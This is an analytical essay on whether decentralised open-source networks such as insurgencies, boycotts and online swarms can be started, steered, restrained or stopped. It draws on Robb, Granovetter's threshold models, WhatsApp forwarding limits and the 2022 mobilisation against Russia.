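# Controlling Decentralised Open-Source Networks: Mobilisation, Steering, Restraint and the Nuclear Comparison

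## What an open-source network is and what controlling one would mean

An open-source network consists of many independent people or groups who pursue a shared goal without a common command and copy whatever works from each other. The American military analyst John Robb developed the idea between 2004 and 2007 to explain why the United States could not put down the insurgency in Iraq. He has since applied it to street protests, election campaigns and the worldwide mobilisation against Russia in 2022, when companies left the Russian market and volunteers attacked Russian websites.

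Such networks are hard to govern because most tools of governance, such as treaties, military orders and licences, work by binding a particular government, person or firm. Nuclear weapons control, the best-known attempt to contain a dangerous technology, deals with a handful of states that each keep their warheads under a chain of command. A network of volunteers has no equivalent party, and governing one may become harder as AI agents (AI systems that take actions with software tools over many steps) begin to act alongside its members. Whether anybody can control such a network depends on what holds it together and on what "control" means, since the word covers several powers that can belong to different people or to nobody.

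### The Iraq insurgency as a bazaar

In July 2004 Robb described the insurgency on his blog, Global Guerrillas, as a "bazaar of violence". It had no conventional centre of gravity, meaning no party, ideology or hierarchy whose defeat would end the war. Local and foreign money paid for diverse groups, which competed but still shared resources, intelligence and funds.

*The Open-Source War* (Robb, 2005), an opinion article in the New York Times, compared the American military's reports of killing or capturing 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month with its estimate of 12,000 to 20,000 insurgents in total. At those rates the insurgency should have disappeared within 4 to 20 months, yet its attacks were still increasing two and a half years after the invasion of Iraq. Robb thought the insurgency was probably either far larger than the official estimate or a resilient network of small, autonomous groups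 that recombined after every loss. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and a hierarchy with plenty of recruits could also absorb such losses. The groups' behaviour was better evidence for a network. New bomb designs spread quickly through the insurgency, and the groups seldom fought each other because they had put their own aims below the shared aim of making foreign troops leave.

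The article doesn't say how many groups there were, and later counts differ. Robb's book *Brave New War* (2007) refers to hundreds of small groups, 75 of them known, according to a reader's notes on the American political site Daily Kos. The columnist David Brooks put the number between 70 and 100, in a passage reproduced in Derivative Works' *David Brooks Writes of "Brave New War" and the Open Source Insurgency*. Robb later put it at 70 in a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on How a Networked Organization Blitzed D.C.* The groups included foreign and local jihadists, Saddam Hussein's loyalists, nationalists who did not want Saddam back, tribes and criminal gangs. Several of these would have been at war with each other if the Americans had not been there.

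In the interview, Robb explains how the groups cooperated. They shared a goal general enough for most of the population to accept, and each group had its own reason for pursuing it and its own idea of success. Groups tried whatever methods were available. When an attack succeeded, the press reported it and other groups copied it, so a method could spread between people who had never spoken. Insurgents also exchanged advice directly. *"Open Source" Insurgents Rise* (2005), a Military.com article, reports that would-be insurgents in the Sahara asked for advice from Iraq on how best to build bombs, and received it.

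Robb's claims about the results deserve more caution than his description of the mechanism. He told a congressional subcommittee in April 2009 that groups of this kind innovated 20 to 30 times faster than the Irish Republican Army had, but he did not explain how he measured this in his opening statement, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Terrorism and the New Age of Irregular Warfare* (2010). In a much-repeated example from *Brave New War*, a 2004 attack on an Iraqi oil pipeline cost about $2,000 and caused over $50 million in lost exports. The passage quoted in Reason's *Open-Source Warfare* puts the return at 250,000 times the cost, but those two sums give about 25,000. In *Money for old rope?*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Maria (2010) allowed that Robb might have sharp insights but accused him of dressing them up in "tech-determinist hyperbole". That criticism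 is fair for his numbers, but his claim that groups with incompatible aims can fight effectively together without a commander does not depend on them.

### Netwar, the older idea

Arquilla and Ronfeldt, analysts at the American research institute RAND, described conflict between networks and states a decade before Robb. *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993) introduced the word "netwar" alongside "cyberwar", and *The Advent Of Netwar* (1996) applied it to societal conflict and crime, short of war, between antagonists who organise more as sprawling "leaderless" networks than as tight-knit hierarchies. Such networks' typical tactic is swarming, in which small, scattered units converge on a target from several directions, strike, disperse and stand ready to do it again. For Robb's kind of network, a swarm is the network while its members are mobilised and converging.

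Netwar is the wider category, and many of its cases have more internal organisation than Robb's example of Iraq. *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future* (Ronfeldt and Arquilla, 2001) describes how activists at the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle formed groups of 5 to 20 people, each of which sent a representative to a council that decided by consensus. Nobody commanded the protest, but the council allowed members to agree on a change of plan. Ronfeldt and Arquilla thought the strongest networks need a convincing story, a common doctrine, good communications and close personal ties. They suspected that networks require more trust between members than hierarchies do.

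Robb's account contradicts them on that last point. The Iraqi groups had little reason to trust each other, but he says they needed only a goal and the visible success of others. If he is right, an open-source network can grow far beyond people who know each other, and without a council like the one in Seattle, both of which make it harder to control. The internet speeds up this growth but is not necessary for it. Ronfeldt and Arquilla point out that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, one of their main examples, started in the early 1990s with telephones and faxes.

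### What it is not

A hierarchy may be secret, scattered and hard to find, but its members take orders, and whoever captures or persuades its leaders can change what the rest do. A covert state proxy is part of a hierarchy, or at least depends on a state, but hides that connection. It can look exactly like an open-source network, since in both cases the attackers deny having a government behind them. The difference is whether a sponsor (a state or organisation that calls for, funds, equips or directs the activity) can give an order and expect obedience. Foreign funding alone does not show that a sponsor has this power. Robb's bazaar received plenty of it, yet no single funder could have called off the war. Mixed cases are common. Ronfeldt and Arquilla expected that some participants in netwar would be agents of a state, while others would try to make states their agents.

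Drone swarms have little in common with these networks beyond the name. The drones may coordinate without a central computer, but one operator owns them, one body of software controls them, and they have no motives that could diverge.

Open-source networks are named after open-source software projects, which they resemble most closely. In such a project anyone may read, change and pass on the program's code, and volunteers do much of the work. Robb drew on Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which contrasts software that a small group builds in isolation with the method of Linus Torvalds, who began the Linux operating system, released early versions often and delegated as much as he could. Raymond likened the Linux community to a bazaar "of differing agendas and approaches". Robb also took "plausible promise", his term for the shared goal, from Raymond's section on the *Necessary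 Preconditions for the Bazaar Style*. Raymond argued there that it is very hard to start a project in bazaar style. Somebody has to write a first version, which can be crude and full of errors as long as it runs and persuades other programmers that it could become something good.

Much of this applies to conflict. Joining is easy, people with different motives can contribute to one result, and everyone can use what works for one participant. Raymond's point about beginnings also applies, because an early attack or protest that visibly works shows strangers that the goal is within reach, just as a crude first program does.

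An insurgency or a boycott has no equivalent of the software maintainer. A software project normally has one or more maintainers, who decide which contributions enter the official version. They can test a proposed change, refuse it, or remove it later if it turns out to be bad. A contributor whose work they reject can copy the whole program and develop it separately, which limits their power, but users can still tell the official version from the copy. An insurgency or a boycott has no official version. When a member bombs a market, no one has reviewed the attack beforehand and no one can reverse it afterwards. Outsiders will also blame the whole network, whatever the other members think of the attack. The comparison with software, if taken too literally, therefore makes these networks look more governable than they are.

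### Four powers that can come apart

Controlling a network may mean being able to start it, steer it, restrain it or stop it. Steering means changing what members aim at or how they act. Restraint means keeping them away from certain targets or methods while the network stays active. A person has one of these powers to the extent that their actions reliably change what members do, including members who disagree.

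An invented case shows how someone can have one of these powers without the others. Suppose a schoolteacher, Anna, learns that a drinks company is draining the wells of a farming valley. She posts a list of the company's brands, a letter that anyone can send to a supermarket, and a call to boycott the firm until it leaves the valley. One shop drops the brands within days. Other people then copy the letter, and a month later about 10,000 people are taking part: farmers, environmentalists, nationalists who dislike foreign owners, and a few employees of a rival. Anna has started a network without having authority over anyone. She only needed a small fraction of the people who saw her post to like the idea.

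Anna then decides that the campaign should concentrate on supermarkets. Meanwhile, a student in another city has got a response from the company's bank by flooding its branches with calls, and thousands of people copy the student. Anna's appeals still reach a large audience, and some people follow them, but she can steer the campaign only as long as her advice looks more promising than the alternatives. Robb describes the same pattern on a larger scale in the Egyptian uprising of 2011, when protesters would follow anybody who led toward removing President Hosni Mubarak and pushed aside prominent figures who wanted to talk about constitutional reform.

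Next, someone publishes the home addresses of the company's drivers. Anna condemns it and asks everyone to leave employees alone. Even if 99 per cent of the 10,000 do as she asks, 100 people remain who may turn up at a driver's house. She cannot expel them, because the network has no membership to revoke. Restraining a network is harder than starting one because even the least willing participants must comply, while starting one takes only a willing minority.

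The company gives in and leaves the valley. Anna declares victory and closes her group, but by then three other groups are running and the boycott continues. One of them wants compensation for the farmers, and another wants the company expelled from the country. Robb observed in 2005 that open-source communities often fall apart once they reach their goal, and he considered whether the United States might end the Iraq insurgency by letting it win. He concluded that it was too late, because the insurgents' goal seemed to be shifting from an American withdrawal to the collapse of the Iraqi government. An off switch is a single action by which one party can end the activity. Anna never had one. The company had something like one in the first weeks, when a concession would have satisfied nearly everybody, but lost it as the demands multiplied.

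The same four questions separate the network from its neighbours.

| Form | Who can start it | Who can steer it | Who can restrain it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Its leadership | Its leadership, by order | Its leadership, through discipline | Its leadership, if discipline holds |
| Covert state proxy | The sponsor | The sponsor, through money, arms and instructions | The sponsor, less reliably | The sponsor, unless the proxy finds other support |
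| Drone swarm | The operator | The operator or the programmer | The programmer, through limits in the software | The operator, while the link works |
| Software project | Anyone with working code | The maintainers | The maintainers, for the official version only | Nobody, once others hold copies |
| Open-source network | Anyone with a goal that others find plausible | Anyone whose example others copy | No single member | No single member |

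An outside party, such as a messaging platform that the network's members rely on, may hold some of these powers in part. An opponent may also raise a rival force. Robb thought this was the approach most likely to work in Iraq, where the United States would give up the state's monopoly on violence and use Shiite and Kurdish militias against the insurgents. He says in the interview that it worked, but in 2005 he called it a depressing option and warned that the militias would take a horrible toll and might persist for decades. This approach can leave a state with a second armed force that it does not control.

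### Why the difference matters between states

A government under attack can see the damage and perhaps which country it came from, but it is much harder to tell whether anybody ordered the attack. If citizens of one state disable the banks of another, the victim's government has to guess whether the attackers' government directed them, tolerated them or knew nothing. If it guesses wrongly and retaliates, the other state will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and may respond in kind. Diplomacy is less useful than usual because a government that did not start the network cannot credibly promise to stop it. Governments that do direct such attacks can also deny it, which makes honest denials less believable.

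Published accounts of past attacks can leave unclear whether a state or a private group was responsible. Ronfeldt and Arquilla describe how Israelis and Palestinians encouraged distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks on each other around 2000. In a DDoS attack, many machines flood a site with requests until it fails. They write that "the Israelis" set up a website where ordinary citizens could download the tools, but do not specify whether a ministry or a private group ran it. At the 2009 hearing where Robb testified, another witness, the technology executive Henry Dreifus, mentioned electronic attacks on Georgia as the prelude to Russia's physical attack but did not say who had carried them out.

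Robb believes something like this happened in 2022, when an online swarm that the American government did not control turned a regional war into a new Cold War and pushed Russia toward China, against the interests of the United States. This is one analyst's reading, and his interviewer immediately said he saw Ukraine quite differently. But a rival government's belief that Washington was directing the swarm would be enough to create the danger Robb's reading points to, even if parts of that reading are wrong.

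Open-source networks are not harmful in themselves. Ronfeldt and Arquilla wrote of netwar's "dual nature", and their cases include terrorist groups and drug cartels as well as the landmine campaign, which had no headquarters and helped to produce a treaty. In September 2000 about 2,000 leaderless protesters blocked fuel deliveries to British petrol stations because they thought petrol was too expensive. Some would call this legitimate protest and others a threat to essential supplies. Volunteers who bring food into a flooded city, each copying the routes that others have found open, also form an open-source network, and so may citizens who defend a country under invasion. A law against all such networks would apply to the flood volunteers as well as to bomb-makers. Rules about particular targets and methods would spare the volunteers, but they require restraint, which no single member of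 a large network can provide.

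## How a network mobilises and how that can be slowed

Anna's boycott needed only a small fraction of the people who saw her post, but most appeals like hers attract almost nobody. In Robb's account, the successful ones pass through similar stages. An event makes strangers angry, they identify with its victim, and a simple goal gives them something to do. A few people act where others can see them, others copy whatever seems to work, and the network breaks up once its members reach the goal or give up on it. At every stage, people have to exchange messages and see what others are doing. A messaging platform that impedes either can therefore slow a network, though it may also slow flood warnings and peaceful protests.

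### From a victim to a crowd

In *empathy triggers*, Robb explains the first stages of mobilisation by how people react to seeing a victim on social media. His examples include a photograph of a pregnant Ukrainian woman on a stretcher after a Russian bombardment, who died along with her baby, and the phone video of George Floyd, an American who died in 2020 under a police officer's knee. Newspapers and television have carried such pictures for a century, but Robb considers their effect muted. On social media, users also see other people's reactions, which are part of what they scan their feeds for. Without choosing to, they model the victim's feelings until the victim no longer seems a stranger, which Robb calls "fictive kinship". Whoever hurt the victim becomes the viewer's enemy, and other viewers who feel the same way become allies. On The Jim Rutt Show, Robb added that people normally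 filter such feelings, since a nurse who fully shared every patient's pain could not get through the day, but that the filters work poorly online.

This is a plausible description of some swarms, but Robb offers no measurements to support it, even for his claim that social networks have rewired people's brains. It also explains successes only after the event, because distressing pictures appear online every day and he gives no way to tell which will bring people into the streets. Not every movement centres on one victim. Rutt, the programme's host, thought that Occupy, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality, owed more to the shock of the financial crisis than to any one incident.

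Angry people still need a shared target. Robb's best example is the Egyptian uprising of 2011, whose members organised largely online and, like the insurgents in Iraq, had their own ideas of success. The one demand they all shared was that Mubarak leave. Governments usually break up a protest by negotiating with its leaders or granting some of its demands, but Robb says this failed because no government could offer enough concessions to satisfy everybody. If Mubarak's government had promised a new constitution, protesters who mainly wanted legal reform might have gone home. Those who wanted jobs or an end to police abuse would have received nothing, and the reformers could not have ordered them to leave. The promise might even have encouraged them by showing that protest brought results.

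That demand united so many people because it left out everything they disagreed about, including who should govern next. For the same reason, they had no common plan when Mubarak fell. Rutt judged that the uprising basically failed, because Egypt ended up under Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, whom he considers an even worse dictator.

Robb's account explains why the protesters could not agree after Mubarak had gone, which distrust of him does not. But distrust may be a simpler explanation for their persistence before then. They may have refused partial offers because they did not trust him to keep them, in which case a united movement with a leader would have stayed in the streets too.

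Robb cites the loose network that helped Donald Trump win the American presidency in 2016 as an example of the usual break-up after success. Its members had many different grievances and saw Trump as a weapon against Washington. They tried out pictures and slogans on a Reddit forum that his campaign did not control, and Trump and Fox News used the ones that did well. After the election the network dissolved, leaving him to face his opponents alone. Occupy faded without a comparable victory. An opponent who can wait may therefore outlast such a network, but a government whose banks or power stations are under attack may not have the time.

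### Two nearly identical crowds

Robb's stages do not explain why copying takes off in one crowd and stops in another that seems just as angry. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how this can happen even when the two crowds are almost identical. In the model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must already be acting before that person joins. In a riot the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person may join 80 others but not two. An instigator has a threshold of 0 and will act alone. Thresholds combine what people hope to gain with what they fear to lose, so two people with the same threshold can have quite different politics.

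Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before joining. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

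The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is acting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, the number of people willing to act is always one more than the number already acting, until nobody is left. In the second crowd the two numbers are equal as soon as one person has acted.

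The average threshold is a poor guide to where a riot will stop. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the average, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people in 100 riot. Just above that value, nearly everyone does. Chance can also change the outcome greatly. If all thresholds from 0 to 99 per cent are equally common in a city and crowds of 100 gather at random, about 37 per cent of the crowds will contain no instigator. Another 14 per cent will contain one instigator but nobody willing to be second. At most one person will therefore riot in roughly half of the crowds, even though all the crowds come from the same city and have the same grievances.

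This makes mobilisation hard to forecast. A survey can measure how many people are angry, but a forecaster would need to know the exact distribution of thresholds, and people may not know their own. A failed protest last month is also weak evidence that the next one will fail.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this unpredictability depends partly on Granovetter's unrealistic assumption that people join exactly when their threshold is reached. They simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at the critical point of Granovetter's bell curve, first with exact thresholds and then with people who acted against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With erratic people, all of the crowds reached it within about 25 steps, because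 someone eventually joined early and closed the gap that had stopped other people from joining. Crowds of 1,000 needed only about ten steps, while groups of ten stayed hard to predict.

People who joined early by accident could also start a riot in a crowd that had too few instigators. This made the outcome harder to predict among people with less interest in rioting, because some crowds rioted that would otherwise have stayed quiet. The result suggests that finding the ringleaders is not a reliable way to prevent a swarm, since in a large network someone else will probably go first.

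Both papers rely on invented thresholds, and in their simple models everyone can see how many others are acting. Members of an online network see only what their friends, feeds and the press show them. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50 per cent would not join a crowd in which 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if 15 of the person's 20 friends are among the rioters, and friends count double, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. When he and his co-workers simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in most versions was one rioter instead of 100. A platform that changes what its users see of each other could therefore change whether they act, even if it doesn't change their opinions.

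### An experiment with committed minorities

Experiments on such tipping points are rare. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, considered the lack of data a major reason why nobody could predict tipping points well. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, group members met in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept pushing a different name.

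In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 per cent of members, and all five groups kept the old name. By the last round, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members in these groups were using the new one. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the other members switched every time. In one of the five comparisons, a single extra confederate separated failure from success, so the sensitivity that Granovetter found in theory also occurs among real people.

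The 25 per cent figure does not carry over to conflicts. Centola and colleagues warn that it is not universal, that it depends on how much past experience people take into account, and that people emotionally committed to an established behaviour would be more resistant to change. Their participants had no reason to prefer one name over another and gained only by agreeing. Someone who is thinking about attacking a bank's website may consider it wrong, fear prosecution or prefer to let others take the risk.

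The experiment also measured whether a minority could win over a whole group, which a swarm does not need to do. Ten thousand people can flood a company with calls even if they are a tiny part of the population. The result is more relevant to disputes inside a network, such as whether to leave a company's drivers alone. In the successful group with the lowest uptake, though, only 72 per cent of the other members adopted the new name. A rule against visiting drivers' homes would not protect the drivers if the remaining 28 per cent ignored it.

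### Friction and the reproduction number

Friction is anything that slows people in passing on a message or joining an action, such as a delay or a limit. Robb has complained that the 2022 swarm against Russia had no circuit breakers, and a limit on forwarding is among the mildest that a platform could install. Its effect depends on the reproduction number R, a term from epidemiology that here means the average number of new recipients each recipient creates. If each recipient has a 0.1 probability of forwarding the message, and those who forward it send it to 20 people, then R = 0.1 × 20 = 2. A thousand recipients lead to 2,000 more, those to 4,000, and the tenth round adds over a million. If the platform limits forwarding to five people, R falls to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The first thousand then lead to 500 more, those to 250, and the message dies out after reaching about 2,000 people.

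A limit can thus have a disproportionately large effect, but only if it pushes R below 1. With a cap of five people, a message will keep spreading if more than one in five recipients forward it to the full five. An alarming video of a victim may well reach that rate.

The calculation also becomes much less favourable when people forward to groups, because WhatsApp limits the number of chats a message can be forwarded to and counts a whole group as one chat. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, found a median of 104 members in the Indian groups they studied, so a message to a group of that size reaches 103 other people. The table gives R for different kinds of forwarding, assuming that everybody reads the message and no two groups share members.

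| Share of recipients who forward | To 20 people | To 5 people | To 5 groups of 104 | To 1 group of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 51.5 | 10.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5.2 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Real values would be lower, since groups overlap and many members ignore what they receive. Even so, if all forwarding went to such groups, a cap of five chats would stop a message only if fewer than about one in 500 recipients forwarded it. With a cap of one chat, the threshold would be about one in 100. The caps also apply to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can simply forward the message again. They mainly restrain people who share without much thought.

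### What WhatsApp's limits have achieved

WhatsApp at first let users send a message to up to 256 chats at once, and later cut the forwarding limit to 20 and then to five. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested these three limits in a simulation. They joined public political groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia, recorded which groups shared members, and simulated a message spreading through the resulting networks. Lower limits slowed the message, but it could still reach everyone within about 60 rounds under any of them. The paper's results section gives the reduction in speed as one order of magnitude, but its conclusion gives a delay of up to two, compared with the original limit of 256.

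Melo and colleagues found that limits delay a message without stopping it, partly because users in their basic simulation never lose interest, so a message that starts to spread eventually reaches everybody. They also tested messages with a limited lifetime, under a cap of five. A message that stayed alive for 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users. But of the real images that appeared in at least two groups, 80 per cent lasted no more than two days. Friction can therefore stop a message for good if it delays the message until people have lost interest.

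The length of the delay varies widely. Melo and colleagues converted the rounds into minutes, using the intervals at which real images had reappeared. In the Indian groups, where some of the posting looked automated, a message reached 60 per cent of users within 200 minutes despite the cap of five, leaving a government or fact-checker very little time to respond. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80 per cent, which is long enough for them to do a good deal.

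The company's own figures are more encouraging. WhatsApp (2020) reported that forwards had fallen by 25 per cent worldwide after its earlier limits. In April 2020 it tightened the limits so that users can send a message that has already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. Within about two weeks, the company claimed that the number of such messages had fallen by 70 per cent (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

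These are the only before-and-after figures here, and they come from the firm that introduced the limits, during a pandemic that was changing how people used their phones. They measure forwarding, but the danger of a message depends on how many people it reaches and what they do next. A fall of a quarter may also be too small to matter. If every recipient forwarded a quarter less, an R of 2 would fall to 1.5 and the message would still spread.

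Liu and colleagues provide newer evidence from a period when both limits were in force. Between October 2023 and June 2024, about 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated data from 5,953 groups, containing more than 5.1 million messages. Some 74,000 of the messages, or about one in 70, had the highest forwarding score, meaning they had been through at least five forwards. Messages still went viral under the limits, though nobody knows how many would have done so without them.

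A fact-checker sorted the viral items from the first three months, and the researchers estimated how each kind spread between groups. Misinformation, hate speech and propaganda spread more widely and deeply than ordinary viral items. Each group passed propaganda on to an estimated 3.82 others on average, compared with 3.47 for ordinary viral items, and the chains were 4.92 steps long compared with 4.77. These small differences multiply along a chain, so by a rough calculation from the averages, propaganda would reach nearly twice as many groups.

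Those estimates are less certain than they look. Liu and colleagues had data from perhaps 2 per cent of the groups and had to infer the rest. In tests on short simulated chains, their method misjudged the length by 17 to 25 per cent, far more than the 3 per cent difference between propaganda and ordinary viral items. The ranking could still be right if the method errs in the same direction for every kind of message. The figure of 3.82 is also not a value of R, because the researchers left out all messages that failed to spread beyond one group.

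None of these studies examined a swarm, and friction could be either more or less useful against joining an attack than against forwarding a message. One message may be enough to make somebody share a video, but people who risk arrest may want to see many others act first. If a delay spreads the early participants over several weeks, too few may be visible at once to bring in the cautious majority. Granovetter also described a "reverse bandwagon", in which some rioters leave and others follow. On the other hand, forwarding limits matter mostly while a network is growing, because an organiser whose channel already has 100,000 subscribers can reach all of them in one step.

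### Warnings and legitimate protest

The obvious objection to friction is that it slows every message, whatever it contains. WhatsApp can limit forwards even though encryption prevents it from reading them, and much of what it slows down is harmless. Liu and colleagues' fact-checker classed 1,149 viral items as ordinary, including greetings, advertisements, news and religious messages, and 628 as harmful. *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021) has similar results for text messages that appeared in at least three groups. Of these, 54.5 per cent contained poems or inspirational quotes and 15 per cent contained jokes and entertainment. WhatsApp concedes that many users forward helpful information.

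A forwarding limit may lead to deaths if it delays a flood warning, but it may save lives if it delays a false rumour. In India, false stories about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp and led mobs to kill more than two dozen innocent people. Someone who reads that kidnappers have arrived in the district cannot easily tell whether the warning is true, and counting forwards does not separate true warnings from false ones. The case for limits is strongest where true warnings have another way to travel, as when a weather service can use radio and television. Protesters whom the government keeps off the air depend on forwarding, so a limit hinders them more than it hinders the government's supporters. A government that could tell a platform to tighten its limits during a protest could use that power to weaken the protest, which is a good reason to fix the limits in advance and apply them to everyone.

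WhatsApp's stricter rule partly answers the objection, because it applies only to messages that many people have already forwarded. It does not hinder someone warning the neighbours that the river is rising, but it does hinder a call for a national demonstration, which depends on the long chains of forwarding that the rule is meant to break.

More selective friction would spare more harmless messages, but someone has to decide what to restrict. Melo and colleagues suggest a quarantine that temporarily restricts suspect users and content, especially during elections. Elections are also when a ruling party has most to gain from declaring its opponents suspect. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) propose a narrower method, which would flag items that fact-checkers have already debunked without breaking the encryption.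 They found that people in Brazil and India kept sharing many such items in public groups after the fact-checks appeared.

Their method would leave true warnings alone, but it would do little against a swarm, because fact-checking takes time and a swarm may need only a few hours to mobilise. Much of what mobilises people is not false anyway. A photograph of a wounded woman on a stretcher can be genuine, and a call to boycott a company contains no factual claim to debunk. To slow messages like these, a platform has to limit forwarding regardless of content, which will also slow the call to a lawful march.

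## The 2022 mobilisation against Russia and the risk of escalation

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within weeks, governments had imposed severe sanctions, hundreds of companies had left Russia or scaled back their business there, and strangers were expelling Russians from online discussion groups. Robb regards this as the moment swarms became dangerous, because the target had nuclear weapons and nobody could call the campaign off. The episode supports him only to the extent that a swarm caused the break with Russia, since governments ordered part of it and the Russian government itself caused another part.

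### Orders, requests and choices

The United States began imposing sanctions on 22 February, two days before the invasion. Sanctions bind the firms and banks under a government's jurisdiction, so a company that gives up a forbidden sale is obeying the law, whatever its managers think of the war. Governments also moved faster than many people expected. In The Jim Rutt Show's interview with the political analyst Samo Burja, *Samo Burja on RU->UKR 23-MAR-2022* (2022), Rutt recalled predictions that removing Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, would take weeks of negotiation, but it took two days.

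*Digital Blockade or Corporate Boycott?* (2023), by the political scientist Alison Lawlor Russell, cites a list kept by researchers at Yale University of companies that pulled back from Russia. More than 600 had withdrawn services by early April 2022, and within six months more than 1,000 had cut back further than the law required.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, used Twitter to urge companies such as Apple, Google, Netflix, Intel and PayPal to stop doing business in Russia. He wanted a "digital blockade" that would make life so inconvenient for Russians that they would stop supporting the war. He also helped to organise volunteer hackers. His government was therefore a sponsor of the campaign, but it had no authority over foreign companies, and several refused its requests.

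Two days after the invasion, Fedorov asked Meta to cut off Facebook and Instagram in Russia. Meta refused because Russian protesters needed them to organise, though it agreed to label and fact-check posts by state media. On 28 February Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN replied that this was neither technically feasible nor part of its mission. Cloudflare, which keeps websites running and protects them from attack, stayed in Russia because its chief executive thought leaving would hurt dissidents and help the government. YouTube was more willing to act, and it removed over 70,000 videos for breaking its rules and blocked many Russian channels. Russell puts the number of channels at 900, but the figure in the newspaper headline she cites is 9,000.

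Meta had refused to block Facebook and Instagram in Russia, but the Russian government banned both after Meta restricted Russian state media in the European Union. It also blocked the BBC's Russian service and independent Russian outlets. From a distance, the loss of Instagram in Moscow that spring looked like the departure of another Western service, although a Russian order had caused it.

"Voluntary" can also mean several things. A firm may have been free to keep selling but unable to collect payment once its customers' banks were off SWIFT. Russell suggests that managers may have wanted to support Ukraine, join a global consensus or avoid retaliation from their own customers. Only the last looks much like a swarm forcing firms out. The exclusion of individual Russians is the clearest case of people acting without orders, but it is also the least documented. Robb mentions expulsions from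 discussion groups but doesn't say how many there were.

### From a boycott to nuclear danger

Robb made his argument mainly in podcast interviews, most fully to Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification. The Jim Rutt Show publishes rough transcripts that neither speaker has revised, and it asks readers to check with the show before quoting them. These transcripts are therefore more reliable for the substance of Robb's remarks than for his exact wording.

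Many opponents of Donald Trump blamed Vladimir Putin for Trump's election in 2016, and Robb thinks that before the war they already formed a loose online tribe with Putin as its chief villain. When Russia invaded, they described him as a new Hitler who would go on to take the rest of Europe. Their anger spread online, and companies and private individuals cut their ties with Russia at almost the same time. Robb considers the result effectively a Western embargo, harsher and quicker than the American government had intended. He had already written about this in August 2022 in *The Perma-War* (Robb, 2022), which describes a wider "war" on anti-democratic forces, including a new cold war with Russia. He writes that "a networked swarm launched it", whereas the American government had started the earlier "wars" on drugs and terrorism.

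According to Robb, the swarm also turned opposition to an invasion, which would end when the invader left, into a struggle against evil with no such limit. Many people began to demand Putin's removal. They dismissed the risk of nuclear war as a bluff, and some even argued that a Russian nuclear strike would prove them right about him. Robb thinks impulsive online crowds overrode the caution that leaders had learned to show nuclear opponents during the Cold War. In his view, the White House was going along with the swarm without understanding it.

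Nothing was in place to interrupt the process, and Robb thought only time or some other event could have calmed the swarm. He suggested that platforms could install circuit breakers to reduce the spread of calls for war or violence during the first weeks, when they grow fastest. Hagens objected that the people who control the platforms would probably rather speed such messages up.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from embargo to nuclear war. Robb cites the strategist Herman Kahn's "ladder" of escalation and says it places an embargo one rung below the use of tactical nuclear weapons. But the ladder ranks actions by how serious they are and does not show that one leads to the next. A country can stay on the same rung for years. Russia was also not cut off from the world. It kept selling oil and gas, which some experts count among the reasons its economy held up better than expected.

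### What Robb expected on the second day

Robb did not predict the swarm. In *John Robb on War in Ukraine*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show released on 25 February 2022, he expected Russia to win quickly and sanctions to erode as one industry after another obtained an exemption. Belgium was already seeking one for diamonds. He thought the United States might eventually be the only country still enforcing sanctions, with business otherwise back to normal. He also believed people were still showing enough restraint to avoid nuclear war, although he worried about those who talked casually of conventional fighting between nuclear powers.

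Robb had studied such networks for almost 20 years and did not expect the corporate exit, so governments may not have planned it either, which supports his argument in one respect. By the following month he and Rutt were talking about "a new network mechanism for collective security", according to the programme notes for The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on Russia-Ukraine Outcomes*. That phrase suggests the swarm could be a way to punish aggression as well as a danger.

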